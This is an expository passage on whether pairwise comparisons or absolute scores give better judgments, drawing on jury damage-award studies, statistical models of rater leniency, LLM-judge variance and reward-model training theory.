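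In three experiments that compared the methods directly, magnitude estimates carried no more information about the acceptability of sentences than yes-or-no judgments or ratings on a seven-point scale. Under some conditions, they also added variation unrelated to the sentences. The instruction to estimate magnitudes is also unclear. Silence is a natural zero for loudness, but a sentence has no obvious point of zero acceptability, and without one people can't say what "twice as acceptable" means.

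Researchers have also tried using magnitude estimation to judge the relevance of search results and the quality of computer-generated text. In RankME, a method for generated text, people see several outputs together and give each a number. Because they see the alternatives, their numbers are comparative judgments. If these numbers are more reliable than ordinary ratings, the improvement could come from magnitude estimation, from seeing the outputs together, or from both.

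### Jurors who agree on outrage but not on dollars

The clearest case of people agreeing on an order but not on numbers comes from American civil law. A jury can make a company pay punitive damages, which punish it for bad behavior, on top of any compensation for the victim. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) found that people broadly agreed about how outrageous a company's actions were and how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards were far more erratic. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) is a less technical account of the same experiment, which the oil company Exxon funded.

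The participants were 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury and already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, from 0 to 6. A second group rated how much the company should be punished, also from 0 to 6, and a third named a sum in dollars.

Different parts of the population put the cases in almost the same order. When Sunstein and colleagues correlated the average punishment ratings of groups that differed in sex, ethnicity, income or age, the median correlation was 0.99. Groups that agreed on the order sometimes still differed in how high their ratings were. Men's and women's average punishment ratings had a correlation of 0.974, but women rated the companies' behavior 0.52 points more outrageous than men did and wanted punishment 0.37 points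 more severe.

The researchers simulated juries to see how predictable verdicts would be. The ten cases came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and sometimes the harm. For each version, a computer drew 12 people's responses at random and took the median as the jury's verdict. It then repeated this with new juries and measured how closely the two sets of 28 verdicts agreed.

| What the jurors gave | Correlation between juries of 12 | Correlation between juries of 30 |
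|---|---|---|
| Outrage rating, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment rating, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Award in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Even juries of 30 agreed less when they set dollar amounts than juries of 12 did when they gave ratings. In one version of a case, 95% of the simulated awards fell between $175,000 and $12.5 million.

Sunstein and colleagues explain this as magnitude estimation without a modulus. The dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, and nobody tells the jurors what a typical award is. One juror may consider $100,000 a severe punishment, and another $10 million. If one generous jury decided every case, it would raise all the awards by a similar factor, and their relative sizes would stay about the same. But each case gets a new jury, so the awards reflect differences between juries as well as differences between cases.

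If this explanation is right, giving jurors a reference should help. In experiments by Michael Saks and colleagues, people's awards for pain and suffering varied much less when they knew the average award for similar injuries or saw examples. But the reference has to be informative. Sunstein and colleagues point out that jurors who learn only that a trivial offense is worth $200 would still not know how much to award in a serious case.

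Another remedy is to have jurors rate the punishment and let someone else convert the ratings to money. Sunstein and colleagues fitted a power function, following Stevens, that turned punishment ratings into dollars. They checked how far each simulated jury's award was from the median award of everyone who had judged the case. For one case, the typical error was $913,481 when juries named dollars and $402,414 when the researchers converted their ratings. Converted ratings were closer to the median award in 25 of the 28 versions, and in the median version the dollar juries' error was more than twice as large. The researchers fitted the function to the same cases they tested it on, so the advantage would probably be smaller with new ones.

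Dollar awards have no upper limit, so a few enormous ones can weaken a correlation even when most awards are in a sensible order. Sunstein and colleagues accept that awards are fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, but reply that companies have to pay the actual dollar amount. Dollars also differ from ratings because jurors who name a sum must judge how much money it takes to hurt a company. Average awards were about $1.01 million against large companies and about $526,000 against medium ones, though company size had no significant effect on outrage or punishment ratings. Some of the disagreement over dollars may therefore be about the effect of a fine rather than about the use of numbers.

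Even so, most of the trouble seems to come when people turn a judgment into a number, much as Stewart and colleagues concluded about tones. The jurors also shared a sense of outrage that could be measured, and a scale with a fixed top and bottom recovered most of it. People who rated a case before seeing any others tended to place it nearer the middle of the scale, but this effect was much smaller than the effect of using dollars.

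The high correlations are at the group level, and individuals within each group still differed considerably. The experiment shows that the ratings are reliable but not that they are valid, because there is no correct level of outrage to check them against. It also doesn't directly support pairwise comparison, because the ratings that agreed were absolute scores and no juror had to choose between two cases.

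## The statistical case for comparison

The statistical case for comparison starts from the fact that shifting two scores by the same amount does not change the difference between them. For example, if one jury set all the awards, its generosity would not change their order. This argument does not depend on a theory of perception, so it applies to LLM judges as well as to people.

### Which errors cancel

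Suppose rater $r$ scores output A, which answers prompt $p$. A simple model treats the score as a sum of four parts:

$$s_A = q_A + c_p + b_r + e_A$$

Here $q_A$ is the output's latent quality, $c_p$ is the prompt's effect on the scores of all its answers (a hard prompt lowers them all, for example), $b_r$ is the rater's leniency, and $e_A$ is a residual error that varies from score to score. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration with confidence*, trace a version without the prompt effect to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who used it to analyze trials of crop treatments.

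If a second rater, $t$, scores output B, another answer to the same prompt, the prompt effect disappears from the difference:

$$s_A - s_B = (q_A - q_B) + (b_r - b_t) + (e_A - e_B)$$

If rater $r$ scores both outputs, the leniency terms disappear too, and only the quality gap and the residual errors remain.

Suppose output A is better than output B by 0.5 points. Leniency varies between raters with a standard deviation of 1, and residual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, all normally distributed. If a different rater scores each output, the variance of the difference is $1^2 + 1^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 2.5$, so its standard deviation is 1.58. The better output then gets the higher score with probability $\Phi(0.5/1.58)$, or about 62%. If one rater scores both, leniency cancels, the variance falls to 0.5, and the probability rises to 76%. If the judge instead compares the outputs side by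 side, and the total error has a standard deviation of 0.4, the probability is $\Phi(0.5/0.4)$, or about 89%.

| Method | Standard deviation of the error | Better output wins |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters score one output each | 1.58 | 62% |
| One rater scores both | 0.71 | 76% |
| One judge compares them directly | 0.40 | 89% |

The rise from 62% to 76% comes from using the same rater twice and requires no comparison. The rise from 76% to 89% depends on the figure of 0.4, which doesn't follow from the algebra. That figure requires judges to make smaller errors when they see both outputs than when they score each one. Under Thurstone's general law, the two residual errors would need a correlation of 0.68, perhaps because the judge's mood affects both. Experiments are needed to test whether comparing reduces error this way.

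### Removing leniency without comparing

A researcher can also remove leniency from scores by subtracting each rater's average, which is called centering. If quality varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 1, and each rater's average comes from 20 other outputs, centering raises the two raters' accuracy in the example from 62% to about 74%. With more outputs per rater, accuracy approaches 76%.

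Centering assumes that every rater got an equally good set of outputs. MacKay and colleagues point out that this may be false. If one rater happened to get the best work, centering would make it look average. Fisher's method avoids the assumption by estimating quality and leniency together from the items that raters share. MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items out of 100. Plain averages needed more than six assessors per item to bring the mean error down to six points, while Fisher's method needed two or three.

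The same subtraction works for prompts. When two models answer the same benchmark questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing the difference on each question, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same advice. The variance of a difference is

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by question halves the variance of the estimated difference between the models' mean scores. This gives the same precision as doubling the number of questions without pairing, and the scores are still absolute.

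*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports that differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. None of this variance remains when a system chooses between answers to one prompt. Much of the apparent agreement between judge and reference can disappear too, because a judge may be able to identify which prompts get poor answers without being able to identify the best answer to a prompt.

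### How much cancels for LLM judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured these components directly. Twelve LLM judges each scored 977 essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1000. The essays were practice for Brazil's national secondary school exam. The most lenient judge averaged 219 points more than the strictest.

| Source of variation in the scores | Share of variance | If one judge scores two essays on one prompt |
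|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 56.7% | Remains |
| Prompt | 3.5% | Cancels |
| Judge's general leniency | 16.7% | Cancels |
| Judge's leniency on one prompt | 1.0% | Cancels |
| Judge's view of one essay | 14.3% | Remains |
| Variation between repeated scores | 7.8% | Remains |

Using one judge for both essays removes 44% of the variance that comes from the judges. If the panel as a whole scores two essays on the same prompt 100 points apart, and the errors are normally distributed, two judges scoring one essay each would put them in that order about 76% of the time, and a single judge scoring both about 83%. The largest remaining error is a judge's tendency to score a particular essay too high or too low, which repeated scoring by the same judge doesn't remove. The table counts mistakes that all twelve judges make as differences between essays, not as errors. These mistakes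 could be substantial, since no judge's scores had a correlation above 0.56 with human scores.

A developer who uses the same LLM judge for everything therefore already has the benefit of constant leniency, but only as long as the judge doesn't change. Sunkavalli tested five model version changes, and all five shifted the scores, by up to 133 points.

### When leniency is more than a constant

Subtraction removes leniency completely only if a rater is equally lenient toward every output. Sunkavalli also had LLM judges score four sets of English essays and found that, on two of them, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to human raters. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A judge that is harsher on strong essays gives scores that are closer together. The underlying order may still be right, but the gaps are smaller, so residual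 error reverses more pairs.

Coarse scales cause a different problem. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) analyzes a model in which each person gives a thumbs-up to every item above a private threshold. Everyone agrees on the order and nobody makes errors, but a person's ratings separate two items only if that person's threshold falls between them. Villemaud and colleagues proved that a nearly perfect ranking of $n$ items needs a number of raters that grows like $n^2$. Sorting by comparison needs a number of comparisons that grows only like $n \log n$. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 raters against about 660 comparisons. This model favors comparisons, though, because it assumes that people can always tell which of two items is better, however close they are.

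Raters may also use their scales in ways that simple corrections can't fix. John Langford, program chair of a machine learning conference in 2012, reported that normalizing reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". Many researchers have concluded that only the order of each reviewer's scores is worth keeping. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) proved that the scores can contain useful information beyond their order.

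In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two reviewers score one paper each, assigned at random, so neither reviewer ranks the papers. Suppose the papers deserve 6 and 5, and one reviewer adds 3 points to everything. If that reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 9 and 5. If not, they are 6 and 8. The gap is 4 when the better paper has the higher score and 2 when the worse one does. A rule that picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that increases with the gap will therefore be right more than half the time. One of their rules would be right 53% of the time here. The advantage over a coin flip is small, but it exists for any two scales on which better papers get higher scores.

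### What a binary verdict throws away

A comparison can have less error than an absolute judgment and still yield less information, because the judge reports only which output won. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, and doubling it is like doubling the number of observations.

Let $\delta$ be the true quality gap. The judge perceives it with normal error of standard deviation $\tau$. If the judge could report the perceived difference as a number, that number would carry Fisher information of $1/\tau^2$ about $\delta$. Instead, the judge reports only whether the difference is positive, which happens with probability $p = \Phi(\delta/\tau)$. The information in a yes-or-no outcome is the squared rate at which $p$ changes with $\delta$, divided by $p(1-p)$:

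$$I = \frac{(dp/d\delta)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\tau^2} \times \frac{\phi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,[1 - \Phi(z)]}, \qquad z = \frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve, and the second factor is the share of the information that remains. For equal outputs, $z = 0$, so $\phi(0)^2 = 1/(2\pi)$ and $\Phi(0) = 1/2$. The share is then $\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/4} = 2/\pi$, or about 64%.

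| Gap in standard deviations | Better output wins | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% |
| 2 | 98% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Comparisons are most informative when judges find them hardest. They become less informative as the gap in quality between the two outputs grows, because one more win for an output that almost always wins adds little information about how much better it is.

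A better yes-or-no question would not avoid the loss. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that a one-bit message about a normally distributed measurement can keep at most $2/\pi$ of its information. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) expresses this loss as a need for at least 1.57 times as many observations. It also shows how to get close to that minimum by making a rough estimate first and then putting the cut-off near it. For comparisons, this means pairing outputs of similar quality. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) applies a similar idea by combining thumbs-up ratings with comparisons, which order the top items far better once it is clear which items are at the top.

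In the earlier example, one rater's two scores carry information of $1/0.5 = 2$ about the quality gap. A direct comparison would carry $1/0.16 = 6.25$ if the judge reported the perceived difference. With a gap of 0.5, a binary verdict keeps 35% of this, or 2.2. The verdict picks the better output 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the scores, but it is barely better for estimating the gap. If the gap were 0.8, the verdict's information would fall to 0.8, well below the scores' 2.

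This calculation assumes that the size of a perceived difference is informative. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, asks whether the information that comparisons discard is "real or illusory". GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 out of 1 to 61% of the answers in a public sample of 480, so its scores did not distinguish those answers from one another.

Including the margin of each win can make a simple analysis less accurate, even when the margins reflect real differences. *When Less Is More* (2025) simulated comparisons in which judges also reported how much better the winner was. Counting only wins recovered the true ranking more accurately than adding up the margins, especially when the margins were noisy. Fisher information describes what an ideal analysis could extract from the data, and simply adding up margins can extract less.

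### When comparisons beat scores

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, analyzed when the lower noise of comparisons makes up for the information they lose over many judgments. In their setup, a researcher collects $n$ judgments of $d$ outputs, either as scores, with $n/d$ per output, or as comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. Scores have noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and comparisons follow Thurstone's model with noise $\sigma_o$. The outputs' qualities average zero and lie between $-B$ and $B$.

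The theorem concerns the minimax error, which is the average squared error per output that the best possible method of estimation would have in the worst case. For scores it is

$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

For comparisons, when $n$ is large enough, it lies between two bounds:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right]$$

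Both errors are proportional to $d/n$. Doubling the number of outputs therefore only doubles the number of comparisons needed, even though it roughly quadruples the number of pairs, because each comparison helps to place two outputs relative to all the others. The choice between formats depends on the two noise levels and on how widely quality varies, not on the size of the project. A researcher can estimate the noise from a small pilot.

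The bounds are too wide to settle most real cases. Since $\kappa$ is at most 1/4, the upper bound is at least 400,000 times the lower one. If $B$ and $\sigma_o$ are both 1, $\kappa$ is 0.022, and scores must be about 100 times as noisy as comparisons before the theorem guarantees that comparisons give the smaller error. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extended the result to other models, including Bradley-Terry, but did not determine the exact boundary. Their simulations suggest that the worst-case bound is far too pessimistic. With $B$ and $\sigma_o$ at 1, the error was at most about 9 times $d/n$, while the 2014 bound allows about 10,000 times $d/n$.

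A rougher calculation gives a usable boundary for many outputs of nearly equal quality. Each verdict then keeps $2/\pi$ of the information, so it is worth a measured difference with variance $(\pi/2)\sigma_o^2$. Each output takes part in $2n/d$ comparisons, and averaging over them gives a squared error of about

$$\frac{(\pi/2)\,\sigma_o^2}{2n/d} = \frac{\pi}{4}\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

Comparisons therefore win if $\sigma_o$ is less than about 1.13 times $\sigma_c$. With the noise levels from the earlier example, the errors are:

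| Method | Squared error per output, as a multiple of $d/n$ |
|---|---|
| Scores, with a new rater each time | 1.25 |
| Scores, with leniency removed | 0.25 |
| Comparisons no more precise than one rater's two scores ($\sigma_o = 0.71$) | 0.39 |
| Comparisons with less noise ($\sigma_o = 0.4$) | 0.13 |

Comparisons easily beat scores from raters of unknown leniency, even if raters are no more precise when comparing. Once the researcher has removed the effect of leniency, comparisons are better only if they are less noisy than scores. A comparison also requires reading two outputs. If it takes twice as long as a score, the last figure doubles to 0.25 and the advantage disappears. In Shah and colleagues' crowd experiments, however, people got through the same material faster by comparing.

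### Which pairs to compare

A researcher rarely has the budget to compare every pair. The chosen pairs form a comparison graph, with a dot for each output and a line between any two that a judge compares. The graph must be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every output to every other. Otherwise each group of linked outputs has its own arbitrary zero point, and the data cannot show which group is better. Shah and colleagues had to leave one of their data sets out of an analysis because its graph was disconnected.

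When answers are compared only with other answers to the same prompt, the verdicts alone cannot establish whether an answer about football is better than one about tax law, because no chain of comparisons connects them. Arena can still rank models because it treats all of a model's answers as one competitor, which links the prompts. Scores from several raters need a similar link. If two raters are not connected by shared items, either directly or through other raters, MacKay and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a more lenient rater from one who got better work.

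Some connected graphs give much more precise estimates than others with the same number of comparisons. Suppose a researcher arranges 100 outputs in a line and has judges compare only neighbors. The estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of 99 estimated gaps, and their errors add up. If judges instead compare every output with one central reference, any two outputs are at most two steps apart. With the same number of comparisons, the variance of the estimated gap between the same two outputs is about 50 times smaller.

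Shah and colleagues proved that this star-shaped design and comparing all pairs are both within a constant factor of the best possible. The line and the barbell are worse by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of outputs. In a barbell, judges compare all pairs within each of two groups but only one pair across them. With 50 outputs in each group, a single pair out of 2,451 determines how the groups stand relative to each other.

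For small budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a sparse graph without bottlenecks in which each output is compared with only a few others. For 100 outputs, it needs far fewer comparisons than the 4,950 required to compare every pair once. A star, which compares every other output with one central output, also needs few comparisons. But if the central output is much better or worse than the rest, nearly every verdict will be the same and carry little information.

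### Errors that favor one output

Everything so far assumes the remaining errors are random. An error that consistently favors one output of a pair doesn't cancel, and collecting more verdicts only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Some errors of this kind arise only in comparisons. Presentation order strongly affected the judges of recorded speech in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026). Suppose the judge in the earlier example adds 0.6 to whichever output comes first. The better output then wins 99.7% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. With a random order, accuracy is 70%, which is lower than with one rater's separate scores. Judging every pair in both orders gives each output the bonus equally often, so the order favors neither in the long run.

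Swapping the order of the outputs doesn't correct for a judge's preference for a distractor feature, such as an assertive tone. If the worse output gets an extra 0.6 for its tone, it appears 0.1 better than the other. One rater's separate scores would then favor the better output 44% of the time, while a direct comparison, which is more precise, would favor it only 40% of the time. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, side-by-side comparisons often revealed preferences, such as one for louder recordings, that were weak or absent in the noisier separate scores.

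## The case for absolute scores

Besides ranking outputs, a developer may need to know whether either of two answers is acceptable, how much better one is than the other, or whether this month's answers are better than last year's. The statistical case for comparison assumes that the goal is to rank outputs.

### When both answers are unsafe

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a stronger bathroom cleaner. Two candidate answers both recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, which releases a toxic gas, but one also suggests opening a window. If the judge has to choose, the answer that mentions the window will probably win. Training then pushes its reward above the other's, as it would for the better of two safe answers. Allowing ties doesn't help, because two excellent answers can tie too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute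 measure of quality.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let people reject all the answers. The reward for an answer $y$ is then the log odds of choosing it over rejection:

$$R(y) = \ln\frac{P(\text{choose } y)}{P(\text{reject all})}$$

A positive reward means that people would usually take the answer rather than reject it. Suppose people respond to two prompts as follows:

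| | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 72% | 24% | 4% | 2.89 | 1.79 |
| Second prompt | 30% | 10% | 60% | −0.69 | −1.79 |

People choose A three times as often as B on both prompts, so in this model ordinary comparisons would give the same result for each. Only the rejections show that both answers to the second prompt are unacceptable. HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier data set, also let people mark both answers as invalid, but used the label only to remove those examples.

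A zero point doesn't prevent mistakes about which answers are above it. Rho and Lee had a small language model continue movie reviews. A sentiment classifier stood in for human judges, and positive text counted as acceptable. When they raised the number of samples per prompt from 1 to 32 and kept the best, average quality improved, but the reward model accepted 210 unacceptable answers, up from 104. If good answers to a prompt are rare, sampling more answers makes it more likely that a bad one gets a high reward by mistake. Rho and Lee reduced these errors to 63 by sampling in two batches and raising the pass mark as the number of samples grew. The simulated judges behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the method could be less effective with real judges.

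The zero point also depends on the prompt, since people tolerate more errors in a poem than in medical advice. The method shows whether an answer is good enough for its prompt, but two answers with the same reward on different prompts may not be equally good.

### When the majority cares less

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of value, and 40% prefer B by 5 units. If everyone votes for their favorite, A wins by 60% to 40%. But the average value of B is higher by

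$$0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$$

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, using feedback from customers who mostly have high incomes. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

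The researchers call anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the training data "hidden context". Here it is the student's income. They proved what happens when a reward model learns from such data under four assumptions: people always choose the answer they value more, they compare random pairs, the data are unlimited, and the model can assign any reward to any answer. Bradley-Terry training then ranks the answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory:

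$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers, and an answer's Borda count is the average share of contests it wins.

With two answers, the Borda count follows the majority. With more, the result between any two also depends on where people rank the others. Suppose the 60% rank three answers A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival 60% of the time. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward even though most people prefer A to B. Now suppose the majority's ranking is A, C, B and the minority's is B, A, C. The average is 80% for A and 40% for B, so A wins. The winner changes even though nobody has changed their preference between A and B, only where they rank C.

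The Borda count ranks answers by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. The Pell Grant example violates this assumption because people disagree much more about one answer than the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. They add that favoring the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", so the average isn't always the right goal.

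Hidden context can also come from the judges' instructions. In a public data set from Anthropic, some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness verdicts scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both sets of verdicts. The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of values for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that range. The rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The comparisons therefore contained some evidence of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which a single reward per answer hid.

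### How much value comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the outcome can get. They use a measure called distortion, which *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) traces to work by Procaccia and Rosenschein in 2006:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility achieved}}$$

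A distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had. The bounds are for the worst possible population of users and assume unlimited data.

In the model, every user's utility for every answer is between 0 and 1. Users make mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by a constant, $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

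$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2} \times \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

Suppose users pick an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. Then $\beta = \ln 99$, or about 4.60, and $D$ is about 2.34. In the worst case, the best method achieves only about 43% of the maximum possible average utility.

In a population close to this worst case, about 10.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.05. The minority chooses the special answer 99% of the time, while the majority chooses against it only 55.7% of the time because its preference is weak. As a result, every answer wins half its comparisons, and no one can identify the special one from the data, even though its average utility is 0.105, compared with 0.045 for each of the others.

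The usual way to train with a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An alternative, Nash learning, looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other permitted model. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, and the bounds depend on whether they do:

| Method | Distortion without a limit | Distortion with a limit |
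|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $D$ | At least $D$ |
| RLHF | More than $D$, at most $D^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |

At a $\beta$ of 4.60, $D^2$ is about 5.5. For large $\beta$, the worst case for RLHF without a limit is at least about $\beta$, while $D$ is about $\beta/2$. If users make two or more comparisons each, the lower bound of $D$ still applies to any method that assigns a probability of at most $1/m$ to an answer that loses to every other, where $m$ is the number of answers.

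The exponential result for RLHF depends on judges comparing a mix of answers very different from the one the model originally produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match. They also point out that Arena estimates its ratings the same way as RLHF, so its top model could have much lower average utility than another model on the leaderboard. These are worst-case results, though, and don't measure how much value is lost in typical training.

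### What inconsistent choices reveal

The distortion results also support comparisons in one respect. If users never made mistakes, the Borda count could have infinite distortion. Their mistakes help because, as in Thurstone's model, how often people choose one output over another indicates how strongly they prefer it.

In the example with A and B, suppose the units of value are those of the Bradley-Terry model. The 60% who prefer A by 1 unit then choose it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who prefer B by 5 choose it 99.3% of the time. A gets 44% of the votes, so B, the more valuable answer, wins. But if everyone is twice as consistent, with $\beta = 2$ instead of 1, A wins with 53%. A developer who doesn't know how consistent people are can't tell from the vote whether the winner is the more valuable answer.

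Gölz and colleagues point out that if one person judged the same pairs many times, the model could recover that person's utilities up to an added constant. But preference data sets typically contain only one verdict on each pair. A reward model can pool verdicts on similar pairs, though doing so also mixes the judgments of different people.

The time people take to choose is another clue to how strong their preferences are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) models a choice as evidence building up to a threshold, which stronger preferences reach sooner. With $\beta = 1$ in the example, the minority would decide in about 43% of the time the majority takes. The paper proves that weighting each choice by its response time can recover the average preference, even if people are anonymous and each makes only one choice. The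 method worked on simulated data and on real choices between money now and money later. The standard data sets for language models don't yet include response times, and reading a long answer might take much longer than choosing.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Comparisons don't record how much better one output is than another, and this matters even if only one person's preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine a developer choosing between two models. One corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the other makes small improvements on two prompts. The second model wins more comparisons, but the developer should prefer the first if the correction is worth 100 and the small improvements are worth 0.2 each.

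An impossibility theorem shows that comparisons between answers can't always identify which model a developer prefers. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models but produce identical comparison data. Any algorithm that uses only these data must choose the same model for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them however much data of this kind it has.

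Bradley-Terry training seems to avoid the problem by estimating how strong a preference is from how often people choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people would choose an answer without an obvious spelling error nearly 100% of the time, and would choose one without dangerous medical advice just as often, although the stakes are different. This is a serious objection to using how often people choose wrongly to measure how much a difference matters, because a difference can be easy to see and still hardly matter.

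The theorem applies only to comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A developer could also judge whether correcting the medical error is worth more than both small improvements, which is also an ordinal judgment. Enough judgments about such trade-offs would show how much each improvement matters.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with the other. Five people judged more than 25,000 pairs, and naming an amount took them roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. If people report these amounts accurately for every prompt and pair, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to them, training on the amounts finds the best permitted model. The amounts show how much better one answer is than the other and make improvements comparable across prompts. But they are graded comparisons rather than absolute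 scores, so they don't show whether either answer is acceptable.

In one experiment, people judged answers to three prompts and then chose between two simplified models that differed only on those prompts. Training on the amounts people would pay favored the model they chose in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. With full-scale training on the real data, the two methods matched people's choices about equally often, at 51.6% for amounts and 51.1% for choices. When each pair was weighted by what people would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on choices did better on style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. Using amounts therefore changed which improvements the model made more than how many. The first experiment is better evidence for the method, because the weighted measure is itself based on payment and so favors training on amounts.

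### Whose units?

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that if developers had people's cardinal utilities, they could maximize welfare directly. But this requires a unit of utility to mean the same thing for each person. The jurors who awarded punitive damages, for example, agreed on how outrageous the conduct was but named very different sums.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so people who name large sums don't dominate. Suppose gaps of 5 units are typical for the minority who prefer B, and gaps of 1 unit are typical for the majority. Rescaling makes the gaps equal, and A wins again. This is the right result if the minority just uses bigger numbers but the wrong one if it cares more, and we can't tell from the scores which is true.

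Gölz and colleagues also assume comparable units when they put everyone's utility between 0 and 1. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same decision threshold, so a hasty person appears to have strong preferences. Each method needs an assumption about whose preferences are stronger, and asking for scores doesn't remove that need. Comparing preferences is much less of a problem for a single developer, or for a standard that everyone has agreed on.

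### Measuring progress over time

Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics and regularly replaces its questions. To keep scores comparable, it estimates an ability $\theta_m$ for each model and a difficulty $d_q$ for each question. The expected score of model $m$ on question $q$ is

$$p_{mq} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_q(\theta_m - d_q)}}$$

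where $\alpha_q$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question as the opponent and an added slope. Unlike a rival model, a question has a correct answer, so winning means solving it. On the current questions, o4-mini, the best model in May 2025, has an estimated score of 17.6%, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6%. Comparisons could also link old and new models through shared opponents, but they wouldn't show what share of the problems either can solve.

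But a new version of the judge can shift the scores, as Sunkavalli found with essays. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the same rubrics. The older version gave partial credit for work that the newer one scored at zero, though it also gave the top mark of 7 less often. A developer who switched judges between tests could mistake the shift in scores for a change in the models being tested.

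### Grading mathematics with rubrics

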